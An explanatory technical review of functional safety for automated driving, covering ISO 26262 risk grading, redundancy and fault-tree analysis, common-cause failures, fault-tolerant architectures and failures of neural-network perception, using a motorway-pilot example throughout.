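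Brewer and colleagues rated a sudden loss of power steering assistance ASIL B, because an engaged driver can still turn the wheel by muscle. If a Level 3 system steers through the same motor, a motor failure also disables lane centring, which is an ASIL D hazard. A steering system that is adequate for a human driver may therefore be inadequate for an automated system. They suggest a second way to steer, such as braking the wheels on one side of the car.

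A hazard can also get different grades in different systems at the same automation level. An unintended turn gets a D if the steering causes it, but a B if the brakes cause it without locking the wheels, because the driver can still steer to correct it.

The team analysed generic designs and left out perception errors that occur when the electronics are working. This is a large omission. Brewer and colleagues cite a *Car and Driver* magazine test in which the lane control of several luxury cars disengaged at least once per mile on average over a 50-mile course. Almost none of those disengagements can have come from broken electronics, but each left the driver to steer, as a malfunction would.

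### What an ASIL demands

An ASIL sets a target for how rarely random hardware failures must violate a safety goal. For ASIL D, the rate must be below 10⁻⁸ violations per hour of operation. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for C and B, though it is only a recommendation for B, and A has no limit. At a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸, a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would average one dangerous failure every 100 days.

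The radar in the running example fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 10,000 times the rate at which ASIL D allows the safety goal to be violated. That doesn't rule the radar out, because a part can fail without violating the goal. But if every unhandled failure violates it, the pilot has to safely handle more than 99.99% of radar failures. Whether a design can do so depends largely on its redundancy.

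The standard also sets targets for two hardware metrics. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot directly violate the safety goal, either because they are harmless alone or because a safety mechanism catches them. Its targets are 99% for ASIL D, 97% for C and 90% for B. The second metric covers latent faults, such as a dead backup that nobody notices until the main part fails, and its targets are 90%, 80% and 60%. Hardware can meet these targets and still fail dangerously too often. A radar with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour that scored exactly 99% on the first metric would have 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, 100 times the limit for ASIL D.

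Software has no such failure rate, so its ASIL determines how developers must work. For example, Kölbl and Leue note that the standard recommends documenting the system's architecture in a semi-formal notation for ASIL A and B, and strongly recommends it for C and D. For C and D it also recommends formal verification, including model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. "ASIL D software" has therefore been developed under a strict process, but has not necessarily been shown to fail less than once in 100 million hours.

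Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, but manufacturers can reduce the cost through ASIL decomposition. If two sufficiently independent parts can each meet a safety requirement alone, each part may have a lower ASIL. A requirement at D can become two at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new grades add up to the original. Engineers record the original grade in brackets, so when a D requirement is split into two at B, each is written "ASIL B(D)".

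In the motorway pilot, one channel might measure the gap by radar and another by camera, each developed to B(D). If both run the same faulty timing software or draw power from the same fuse, they are not independent and the decomposition is invalid. The lower grades save development effort but leave the hardware target unchanged, so the two channels together must still violate the safety goal fewer than 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

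### Disputed ratings

Analysts can reach different ASILs for the same malfunction, and small disagreements matter because the ASIL depends on the sum of the class numbers. If one team rates both exposure and controllability one class higher than another team does, their ASILs end up two grades apart. ASILs D and B, for example, have hardware targets that differ by a factor of ten. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that even their list of malfunctions depended on how the analysts defined the functions and interpreted the guide words.

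Exposure is the rating most open to argument. For the frozen radar, analysts might describe the situation as "the car ahead brakes hard". Hard braking takes up far less than 1% of driving time, which suggests E2 and, with S3 and C3, only ASIL B. But the standard also allows analysts to rate exposure by how often a situation arises, and a situation that drivers meet about once a month is E3, which raises the result to ASIL C. If the analysts describe the situation as "following another car on a motorway", exposure is E4 and the result is ASIL D.

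The standard partly addresses this by forbidding analysts from dividing situations so finely that the ASIL becomes inappropriately low. There is also good reason to prefer frequency to duration here, because a frozen radar can go unnoticed for an hour, and the danger depends on whether the car ahead brakes at any time in that hour, not on how long the braking lasts. B seems too low for a fault that persists like this.

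Exposure also changes with the ODD. A manufacturer that limits its pilot to motorways can argue that the pilot almost never encounters pedestrians. If an update later lets the pilot drive in cities, it encounters them on every trip, and a malfunction that was rated E2 may need to be rated E4. With S3 and C3, this raises the malfunction's overall rating from B to D, although no part has changed. The obvious remedy is to repeat the analysis whenever the ODD changes and to count only the hours in which the pilot is driving. Even then, a low exposure rating for an excluded condition, such as snow, assumes that the pilot reliably detects snow and stays off. The 48 situations in the lane-centring study do not include weather.

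Simulation can replace some of the judgement. *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018) divides a vehicle's possible states into cells and uses a simulator to estimate the probability of moving from one cell to another at each time step. The method then works backwards from an accident to the most probable sequences of events behind it. The paper applies it to an automated car with failing electronic brakes and a stationary vehicle in its path. The same method could show how often the frozen radar leads to a crash at different gaps and speeds. The failure probabilities may still come from expert opinion where data are lacking.

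### Controllability without a driver

The controllability rating is harder to adapt to a car without a steering wheel or pedals, because no driver can act to avoid harm. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate such a car. If every malfunction gets C3, the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure. Many malfunctions of the driving system at motorway speed would then be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. That grade is defensible for each malfunction, but if most hazards get the same grade, engineers can no longer use it to decide which to work on first.

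One reply is that ISO 26262's definition of controllability covers everyone involved, including passengers and people outside the vehicle, so a pedestrian's ability to step away from a slow shuttle counts. This helps at walking pace but makes little difference at 110 km/h. Another reply is to count the vehicle's other systems. Brewer and colleagues accept that a sufficiently independent system could improve controllability, though they did not assume one because no rule requires manufacturers to fit it. An independent emergency brake might then lower the motorway pilot's controllability rating from C3 to C2.

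It seems better to keep the C3 rating and treat the emergency brake as part of the solution. If the analysts lower the rating because of the brake, the safety goal gets a lower ASIL and the brake can become an unstated assumption. If they keep ASIL D and decompose it between the pilot and the brake, the brake gets an explicit requirement and the engineers have to show that it is independent. The same applies to driver monitoring at Level 2. A camera that keeps the driver attentive could justify ASIL B instead of ASIL D, but Brewer and colleagues point out that the monitoring system would then need its own safety assessment.

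Kölbl and Leue go further and treat the whole automated driving system as a single function with three safety goals, all at ASIL D. Engineers normally apply ISO 26262 to one vehicle function at a time, such as steering or braking, and often rely on the driver to cope when one fails. Under the three goals, the system must always send driving commands to the vehicle, enter an emergency mode when it fails, and keep that mode running long enough to reach a safe state. Engineers can test whether the vehicle meets these goals and no longer have to judge whether a driver could cope with a failure.

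### The third edition

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, and its third edition is well advanced. Member countries are voting on drafts that include ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), on hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), on supporting processes. The ballot opened on 14 October 2026 and closes in early January 2027. The safety certification company UL forecast publication in 2027 in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024). The training firm Omnex forecast the second quarter of 2028 in *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), but it also expected this ballot only at the end of 2027. The ballot began a year earlier than that, so publication in 2027 now looks more likely.

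The severity, exposure and controllability ratings belong to Part 3, now called "Concept phase". It will be renamed "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, the entry for the project from DIN, the German standards institute. Ward (2025), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, a presentation from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, listed open questions for the revision, including how to handle conflicts with the separate standards for cybersecurity and for functional insufficiencies, and how to deal with newer documents such as ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving. The new drafts of Parts 5 and 8 exclude nominal performance from their scope, so manufacturers will still need other standards for a pilot that misjudges a gap while its radar, camera and computer are all working.

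## Redundancy and the probability of losing the function

The motorway pilot's radar fails about once in 10,000 hours. If radar were the only way to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, the pilot would lose that measurement just as often. Engineers add a second sensor, such as a camera, and design what the car does when one fails. The benefit depends on how often both sensors fail together and how long the car keeps driving with only one working.

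### Responses to a fault

Engineers describe such designs as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, but they use the words inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that many publications on automated driving never define them. Some authors call a car fail-operational only if it can carry on as before, while others require only enough function to reach a safe stop. Stolte and colleagues start from the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and define four responses to a fault:

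- A fail-operational system stays in a safe state and performs its function at least as well as its normal specification requires.
- A fail-degraded system stays in a safe state and performs its function less well.
- A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it is safe.
- A fail-unsafe system cannot maintain a safe state.

If the radar fails and the pilot can continue at 110 km/h using its camera, it is fail-operational for that fault. If it has to slow to 80 km/h because the camera has a shorter range, it is fail-degraded, and if it pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops, it is fail-safe. The same car may be fail-unsafe when the radar and camera fail together. "Fail-operational" therefore means little without a list of the faults it covers. Stolte and colleagues point out that a single uncovered combination of faults invalidates the label for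 a whole system.

The label also depends on which part of the car it describes. In one example, two electric motors turn the steering rack. A motor that stops producing torque after a fault is fail-safe, because it doesn't push the wheels the wrong way. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough for safe but weaker steering.

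Reaching a minimal risk condition does not guarantee safety. A car that stops in its lane just beyond a bend may be working as designed and still pose an unreasonable risk.

### The time available

At 110 km/h the pilot cannot reach a safe state immediately. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes about 15 seconds and 233 m, which may be enough to reach the hard shoulder, but the car has to keep steering and detecting obstacles until it stops.

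Safe Halt, an emergency system from a German research project, provides redundancy without duplicating the whole driving system. While the car drives normally, its main software keeps preparing an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main software fails, a separate unit with its own obstacle detection steers the car along the most recent path and brakes for anything in the way. However, if the main software planned that path badly just before failing, the car could still stop in a poor place.

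A system must respond to a failure within the fault-tolerant time interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) defines this interval as the time after which a failure becomes critical and by which the system must have reached a safe state. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) divides the response into detection and reaction, which together must fit within the interval.

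If the pilot's radar freezes just as the car 60 m ahead brakes, the pilot has about 2.0 seconds to start braking equally hard. If it takes 0.5 seconds to detect that the radar and camera disagree, 0.3 seconds to switch to the camera and 0.2 seconds to build up brake pressure, it has 1 second to spare. At a gap of 40 m, it has 1.3 seconds to respond and only 0.3 to spare, and at 30 m the same response comes slightly too late. A longer following distance can therefore make up for slower fault detection.

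Engineers can measure the interval by injecting faults. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) use test vehicles and simulations to measure the time from the injected fault until a threshold for a hazardous event is exceeded. They repeat this for each relevant combination of malfunction and driving situation, and use the shortest time for each hazard. Using the shortest time is the right choice for safety, but it can still be too long if the list of situations is incomplete.

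### A fault tree for forward sensing

A fault tree connects an unwanted event to its possible causes through gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. For independent events with small probabilities, an OR gate roughly adds the probabilities and an AND gate multiplies them.

For the motorway pilot, the event at the top is the loss of forward sensing within an hour of driving. The figures are illustrative:

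- **Loss of forward sensing** (AND): 10⁻⁸
  - **Radar fails** (OR): 10⁻⁴
    - Transmitter or receiver fails: 6 × 10⁻⁵
    - Processor fails: 3 × 10⁻⁵
    - Power supply fails: 1 × 10⁻⁵
  - **Camera fails**: 10⁻⁴

On these figures, adding the camera reduces the probability of losing forward sensing by a factor of 10,000, to once in 100 million hours, which is the hardware limit for ASIL D. But the calculation assumes that the pilot notices every failure and that the radar and camera fail independently.

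Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch explain in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems* that disagreement between two parallel units can reveal a failure but does not identify the faulty unit. To know which sensor to use, the pilot needs a third measurement or a sensor that can diagnose itself. If 1% of radar failures go unnoticed and the pilot keeps using the wrong distance, the tree needs another branch with a probability of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the probability that both sensors fail independently.

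Fault trees also help engineers find weak points by showing the cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. The tree above has three, each pairing the camera with one part of the radar. In *Computer-Aided Design of Fault-Tolerant Hardware Architectures for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2023) counted the cut sets in two designs for redundant driving computers. The design with one control unit had two single failures and four pairs of failures that would disable it, while the design with two control units had one single failure and 67 pairs.

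Julitz and colleagues concluded that the design with two units would take more effort, because more of its components need very low failure rates. However, they assumed that components fail independently, which probably overstates the reliability of the single unit. Water in the housing or an overheated circuit board could disable several of its processors at once, whereas engineers can install two units in different parts of the car.

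### Failures with a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a voltage spike or a faulty software update, disables several redundant parts. Reliability assessments usually account for such failures with the beta-factor model, which the general safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. The model splits a part's failure rate λ into an independent rate, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause rate, βλ.

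If each sensor fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in an hour and β is 5%, the probability of losing both is

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The camera now reduces the probability of losing forward sensing by a factor of about 20, not 10,000. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. In this simple model, a shared cause disables every channel, so adding a third channel changes almost nothing. Making both sensors ten times as reliable would cut the total to 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the probability of losing the function would still be only about 20 times lower with two sensors than with one. In general, redundancy cannot improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β.

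| Common-cause share β | Probability of losing both in an hour | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 900-fold |
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 20-fold |
| 15% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7-fold |
| 30% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3-fold |

Engineers often have to estimate β by judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital safety systems in nuclear power plants, describes a checklist by Humphreys that grades a design on eight factors. The resulting β runs from 0.1% for the best grades on all eight to 30% for the worst, which is nearly the whole range in the table. Even at 0.1%, the pilot would lose both sensors about 11 times as often as the ASIL D limit allows. To meet the limit, the pilot would need more reliable sensors, or the car would have to be able to stop safely without either of them.

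Field data suggest that engineers tend to underestimate β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They estimated β at 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For instruments that measure pressure, temperature, level and flow, the closest match to a car's sensors, they estimated 15%, compared with the handbook's 6%.

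These numbers do not apply directly to cars. Hauge and colleagues counted dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected, mostly among groups of similar devices. The results also varied widely between installations, and some installations had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. A radar and a camera should share fewer weaknesses than two identical pressure gauges, but 5% may still be an optimistic assumption if the sensors share a power supply, a computer or a software supplier.

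Different sensors can also miss the same object when nothing has broken. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that both radar and lidar fail to separate from the background. A β estimated from hardware records does not cover such cases.

### Repair, order and degraded states

The fault tree above gives only a probability for one hour, whereas a Markov model describes what the car does during that hour. The model lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them, assuming that those rates depend only on the current state. Four states are enough for the pilot's sensing: both sensors work, one works, neither works, or the car has stopped safely.

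With β at 5%, one of the two sensors fails independently at a rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the pilot then takes 15 seconds to stop, the probability that the other sensor fails during the stop is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The car therefore loses both sensors one after the other at a rate of 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. A prompt stop makes this sequence over 100 times less likely than in the fault tree, but it does not reduce the 5 × 10⁻⁶ from shared causes, which leave no working sensor to stop with.

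If the pilot keeps driving after one sensor fails and nobody repairs the sensor, the probability of losing both through separate failures over 1,000 hours rises to about 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for a shared cause. Independent failures, a minor problem when the car stops or is repaired quickly, become a major one when it drives for months with a dead sensor.

The order of failures can matter too. Suppose a switch transfers control from the radar to the camera when the radar fails. If the switch breaks before the radar does, the pilot can't use the camera, but if it breaks after the transfer, no harm follows. An ordinary AND gate treats both sequences alike. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) uses extra gates for failures that matter only in a certain order and for spare parts that start working when another part fails.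 Their software translates the tree into a Markov model and solves it.

They worked with BMW but used example designs and failure rates rather than the company's own. Their trees had up to 300 elements, and the software could evaluate them in minutes. It can calculate how long a damaged car is likely to keep working, or the probability that it fails completely during the next hour's drive. These results are useful for deciding whether a car with one failed sensor may finish its journey.

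The number of states grows quickly, however, and a system with 30 parts that can each work or fail has more than a billion. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates the expected remaining life in every state, even when several parts can fail at once. Two systems with the same number of failed parts can have very different remaining lives, depending on which parts have failed. In tests on 22 networks, repair rules based on remaining life saved a median of 4.2% compared with repairing after a fixed number of failures. The algorithm assumes that the parts have interchangeable failure behaviour, which fits three identical computers better than a radar and a camera.

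A crashed program can often restart while the car is moving, which is a kind of repair. Heinrich and colleagues simulated two control units that each ran two copies of the software. After 12 months the system had been available 99.8% of the time, but its reliability was only about 86%, meaning that about one system in seven had failed completely at least once. Reliability is the more relevant figure for a motorway pilot, because a five-second restart hardly affects availability but leaves the car without control for 153 m.

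### Four designs for a motorway pilot

In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to arrange redundancy in a Level 4 motorway pilot, which cannot rely on a driver. They used stochastic activity networks, diagrams in which timed events move a system between states, and solved them with the same mathematics as a Markov model.

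- In the voting design (triple modular redundancy), three complete driving systems run different software, and two simple voters select an output that at least two of them roughly agree on.
- In the shared-checker design (channel-wise doer/checker/fallback), one system drives, another constantly plans an emergency stop, and a third checks both. The car stops after any failure of these systems.
- In the layered design (layer-wise doer/checker/fallback), the main system and the emergency system each have their own checker. The main system can keep driving after the emergency system has failed.
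- In AD-EYE, a supervisor sets limits for the main system and transfers control to an emergency system if the main one exceeds them. Nothing checks the emergency system's output.

If no system can produce a usable command, all four designs fall back on a stored emergency stop, which the car performs without new instructions.

Drago and colleagues gave every complex system a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and every simple voter or selector a rate of 10⁻⁶. In the baseline, 12.5% of the complex systems' failures had a shared cause, 30% produced wrong commands instead of no output, and the stored stop succeeded 85% of the time. For the voting design, they also tried rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per hour for three healthy systems failing to agree, for example because each plans a different but acceptable path.

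The ranking of the designs depends on the measure. In the table, "safety" is the probability that a car has not reached an unsafe state, over periods of up to 35,000 hours, and "reliability" is the probability that it is still driving. The last column ranks the designs by the share of cars that eventually stop safely instead of ending in an unsafe state.

| Design | Safety | Reliability | Safe ending in the long run |
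|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | Best | Third | Low |
| Shared checker | Second or third | Fifth | Second |
| AD-EYE | Fourth | Fourth | Best |
| Voting, rare disagreement | Second or third | Best two | Low |
| Voting, medium disagreement | Fifth | Best two | Low |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | Worst | Worst | Better than the other voting versions |

The layered design performs well on safety for many thousands of hours because it can tolerate several failures. But if it keeps driving long enough, further failures accumulate and more of its journeys end unsafely. The shared-checker design stops operating early, so it is less reliable, but its safety declines more slowly.

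The poor result for frequent disagreement follows largely from the assumptions. At 10⁻⁴ disagreements per hour and an 85% success rate for the stored stop, disagreements alone lead to an unsafe state 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is more often than any single driving system fails. A voting design therefore needs to compare paths without treating harmless differences as faults.

The long time horizons also make the ranking less applicable to real cars. The model includes no repairs, and its results start at 5,000 hours. A private car driven an hour a day reaches that after almost 14 years, and a robotaxi driven 12 hours a day after almost 14 months. Most owners would have a failed computer repaired long before then, which would reduce the layered design's main weakness. For a well-maintained fleet, the design's high safety in the earlier period seems more relevant than its poor long-run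 result.

### Sensitivity to the assumptions

Drago and colleagues tested whether their conclusions held when several inputs changed. Raising the common-cause share from 5% to 20% lengthened the average time before a car stopped operating, and hardly affected the share of safe endings or the ranking of the designs. The longer time is compatible with the two-sensor example, in which common causes dominate, because it is measured to any stop, including a safe one. If each of three systems fails at a fixed rate, shared causes make some of the failures happen together, so the first failure comes later on average. The model also has no repair, so separate failures have thousands of hours to accumulate. The result therefore does not show that common causes are harmless in a car that is repaired promptly.

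The proportion of failures that produce wrong commands made more difference. Raising it from 10% to 50% clearly increased unsafe endings in the layered design and mildly increased them in the voting design. It had little effect on AD-EYE and the shared-checker design, which try to stop at the first failure. Those two depended more on the stored emergency stop, whose success rate ranged from 75% to 95% in the study. Engineers who choose such a design should therefore put much of their testing into the emergency stop.

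The failure rates are preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group. Multiplying all of them by the same factor did not change the ranking of the designs, but this is a weak test, because making every part fail sooner mostly preserves the order. The ranking could change if one design used simpler and more reliable parts than another. AD-EYE's emergency system, for instance, uses simplified perception, yet it has the same failure rate in the model as a complete driving system. The model also excludes common-cause failures of the two identical voters, on the grounds that engineers can fully verify such simple units, but a mistake in their shared specification would still affect both.

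If 1% of radar failures go unnoticed and β is 5%, the pilot loses correct forward sensing about 6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Halving β lowers this rate by 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, halving the share of unnoticed failures lowers it by 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, and halving the probability of two separate failures lowers it by less than 0.005 × 10⁻⁶. The manufacturer would therefore learn more from studying what the pilot's own sensors share than from refining its estimate of how often two unrelated failures coincide.

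### Permission to stop

The hardware a car needs also depends on what it has to do after a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) studied this with a hypothetical Level 4 city car that had 18 components, eight of them sensors. The study scored the car's perception in conditions such as night, rain and fog, relative to the undamaged car. The car had to retain 70% of its normal perception performance to keep driving after a fault, but only 50% to make an emergency stop.

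The design failed when the car had to keep driving after sensor faults. It had enough sensing overall but not in every direction, and it fell short in six cases. In the worst case, which was very close to the running example, the car was in fog with its radars not working and could not measure the relative speed of objects ahead well enough.

Ferreira and Fallahi then varied the required response for five types of sensor fault, which gave 32 combinations of rules. The unchanged hardware passed under four of them, all of which let the car stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure. Under two of the four, the designers could also remove the rear camera. When the rules let the car stop after any of the five faults, the number of directional shortfalls across all the tests with one sensor removed fell from 292 to 73.

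The model sets a lower threshold for stopping than for continuing to drive, so the car needs less hardware to stop. Even with this lower threshold, the rear camera was the only component the designers could remove by itself, and they found no pair they could remove together. They had more options when they turned sensors to face other directions or combined the functions of two similar sensors. The best of these options saved about 5.5% of the car's lifetime cost in the model.

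All the inputs are synthetic, so the percentages do not apply to any real car. The costs also leave out towing, interrupted journeys and vehicles out of service. Including them would make frequent stops less attractive. More importantly, the model treats an emergency stop as acceptable once the car can sense well enough to perform it, and does not estimate the danger of standing still in traffic, which is greater on a motorway than on most city streets. If there is no hard shoulder and the motorway pilot has to drive another 2 km to the next exit, it needs working sensors for over a minute at 110 km/h, so the threshold for continued driving may be more appropriate.

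## Failures of learned components when nothing is broken

A second sensor helps when the first one fails, but the motorway pilot can also hit someone when every part is working. Suppose a driver whose car has broken down is standing in the lane at night, wearing a dark coat. The camera delivers a sharp image and the computer processes it on time, but the neural network that detects people does not detect the driver.

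A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a large collection of labelled examples. Engineers don't write a rule for what a person looks like, so when the network misses one, there is no faulty line of code to correct. New hardware would not help either, because the same weights produce the same output for the same image. The miss is still a failure, because the pilot requires the network to report people in the lane. It most closely resembles a systematic failure, but nobody can say which weights are wrong, and changing them to catch this person may cause the network to miss somebody else.

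### Functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover the missed person. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases because it addresses hazards caused by functional insufficiencies in specification or performance. The pilot's specification is insufficient if it never mentions people on motorways, and its performance is insufficient if the specification does mention them but the network misses those in dark coats. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into unsafe behaviour, here a dark coat on an unlit road. The insufficiency may be present for years before the car encounters that condition.

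The standard applies to automation Levels 1 to 5 and to emergency systems such as automatic braking. It covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Developers aim to shrink the known-unsafe and unknown-unsafe sets until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can shrink the known-unsafe set by retraining the network, adding a sensor or narrowing the ODD. They have to find unknown-unsafe scenarios, by analysis or by driving, before they can shrink that set.

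How much retraining on recorded failures reduces risk depends on how the risk is spread across scenarios. Suppose a test fleet records ten dangerous misses in a million hours. If all ten involve people in dark coats, one round of retraining could remove most of the risk. If they come from ten different scenarios out of a thousand equally rare ones, fixing all ten removes only 1% of the risk, and the next million hours will produce roughly ten new misses. Whether failures repeat is therefore better evidence about the scenarios not yet found than the number of failures is.

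ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this work to AI, mainly machine learning. It covers insufficient outputs of AI elements as well as their systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it includes the kinds of failure covered by both earlier standards. It also covers the effect on the vehicle of AI outside it, such as a roadside system that detects objects. It describes safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that the risk is acceptable, and a 2024 draft has chapters on choosing metrics and thresholds, on system architecture and on data. It does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both still in force, though ISO marked them for revision in October 2025 and February 2026 respectively.

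### Failure modes of perception

An analyst can list the failure modes of a perception network without knowing how it works, by asking how its output could differ from the real scene.

| Failure mode | Example on the motorway | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No detection of a person in the lane | No braking |
| Ghost object | Shadow of a bridge reported as a stopped car | Hard braking in front of following traffic |
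| Wrong class | Person reported as a traffic cone | Pilot does not allow for a step sideways |
| Wrong position | Stopped car placed in the next lane | Braking too late or not at all |
| Late output | Detection arrives half a second late | Car travels another 15 m before braking |
| Misplaced confidence | Wrong output with a 99% confidence score | Pilot overrides a correct radar signal |

Networks usually attach a confidence score to each output, and the scores are well calibrated if outputs scored at 99% are right 99% of the time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A network can do well on one and badly on the other. If the pilot slows down only when confidence is low, a wrong output with a high score will not trigger the slowdown.

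To see how a missed object becomes a hazard, suppose the person first becomes visible to the camera at 120 m. At 110 km/h, the car needs 78 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². The network processes ten images a second and passes its detections to a tracker, which links them into objects over time. The tracker requires three detections in a row to confirm an object, so that a single false detection doesn't set off the brakes. Confirmation takes 0.3 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, so the car travels 15 m before slowing and stops 27 m short of the person.

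Now suppose the network misses the person for the first 1.5 seconds. The tracker has no detection to confirm, so the planner, which sets the car's path and speed from the list of tracked objects, holds 110 km/h. The car starts braking 59 m from the person and hits them at about 54 km/h.

Missing up to eight images in a row would have done no harm. If the network missed one image in ten at random, the chance of missing nine in a row would be one in a billion. But successive images of the same person are nearly identical, so whatever hid the person in one will probably hide them in the next. Accuracy per image is therefore a poor measure of the risk of a long run of misses.

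A learned component's failure is also harder to detect than a dead radar. Software can check whether a frozen sensor is repeating a value, but a network's output of "empty road" looks the same whether or not the road is empty. Only a different source of information, such as radar or a second network, can reveal the error.

### Injecting errors into a simulated drive

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often perception errors end in a crash. They altered the information that perception passed to the control software instead of simulating faulty sensors, so the results do not depend on why the error arose. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights, through a gap between five vehicles that had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. The team ran 18,356 crossings, 9,661 of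 them with error injection switched on.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated by an angle | 2.5 times |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Late output | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distance | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

These ratios understate the danger of an error once it occurs. In half of the test conditions, the simulator decided once per run whether to inject a lasting error, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so on average about 18% of those runs contained one. The car crashed in nearly 5% of all runs under these conditions, compared with a little over 1% of runs without injection. This implies that it crashed in roughly one in five runs that contained a lasting error.

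The effect of an error also depends heavily on the scene, which the averages don't show. When the missed or ghost vehicle was the first in the line of traffic, the odds of a collision were 6.1 times the baseline. When it was the third, they fell to about a quarter of the baseline, presumably because the error led the car to choose a different gap. Rotating positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues attribute much of this to the layout and traffic of their junction. An FMEA that gives "missed vehicle" a single severity rating would average over such differences.

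The second measure, the closest distance to another vehicle, is less convincing. It fell from 8.6 m to 7.0 m with error injection on, but the fall was nearly as large at an error probability of 1% (1.6 m) as at 50% (1.8 m). Many of the 1% runs contained no errors, so something else probably differed between the runs with and without injection. The collision odds are more plausible, with no significant change at 1% or 5% and an 8.5-fold rise at 50%.

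### Errors that spread between modules

An error in one module can cause errors in the next, as the missed person did in the tracker. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, separate primary errors, which a module makes even with good input, from propagated errors, which bad input triggers. Logs don't record which is which, so the method has to infer it from timing. In their numerical test, a downstream module fed by other modules has the error rate

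λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ·exp(−β(t − tⱼ)).

Here λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, and the sum runs over all earlier upstream errors, at times tⱼ. Each upstream error triggers α further errors on average, and β sets how quickly its influence fades. The test used λ₀ = 0.5 per unit of time and two upstream modules that each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, with α = 0.3. The long-run downstream rate is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so upstream errors trigger about a fifth of the downstream module's errors, which engineers could not remove by improving only that module.

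Pan, Zhang and colleagues then tried the model on a simulated car. They injected errors into its camera-based and lidar-based detection and counted the errors in the module that locates objects on the road. They based the injection probabilities on published tests in bad weather, for example 40% for the camera and 25% for the lidar in snow, and 60% for both in fog. They ran each 200-second scenario 30 times, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds, and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20.

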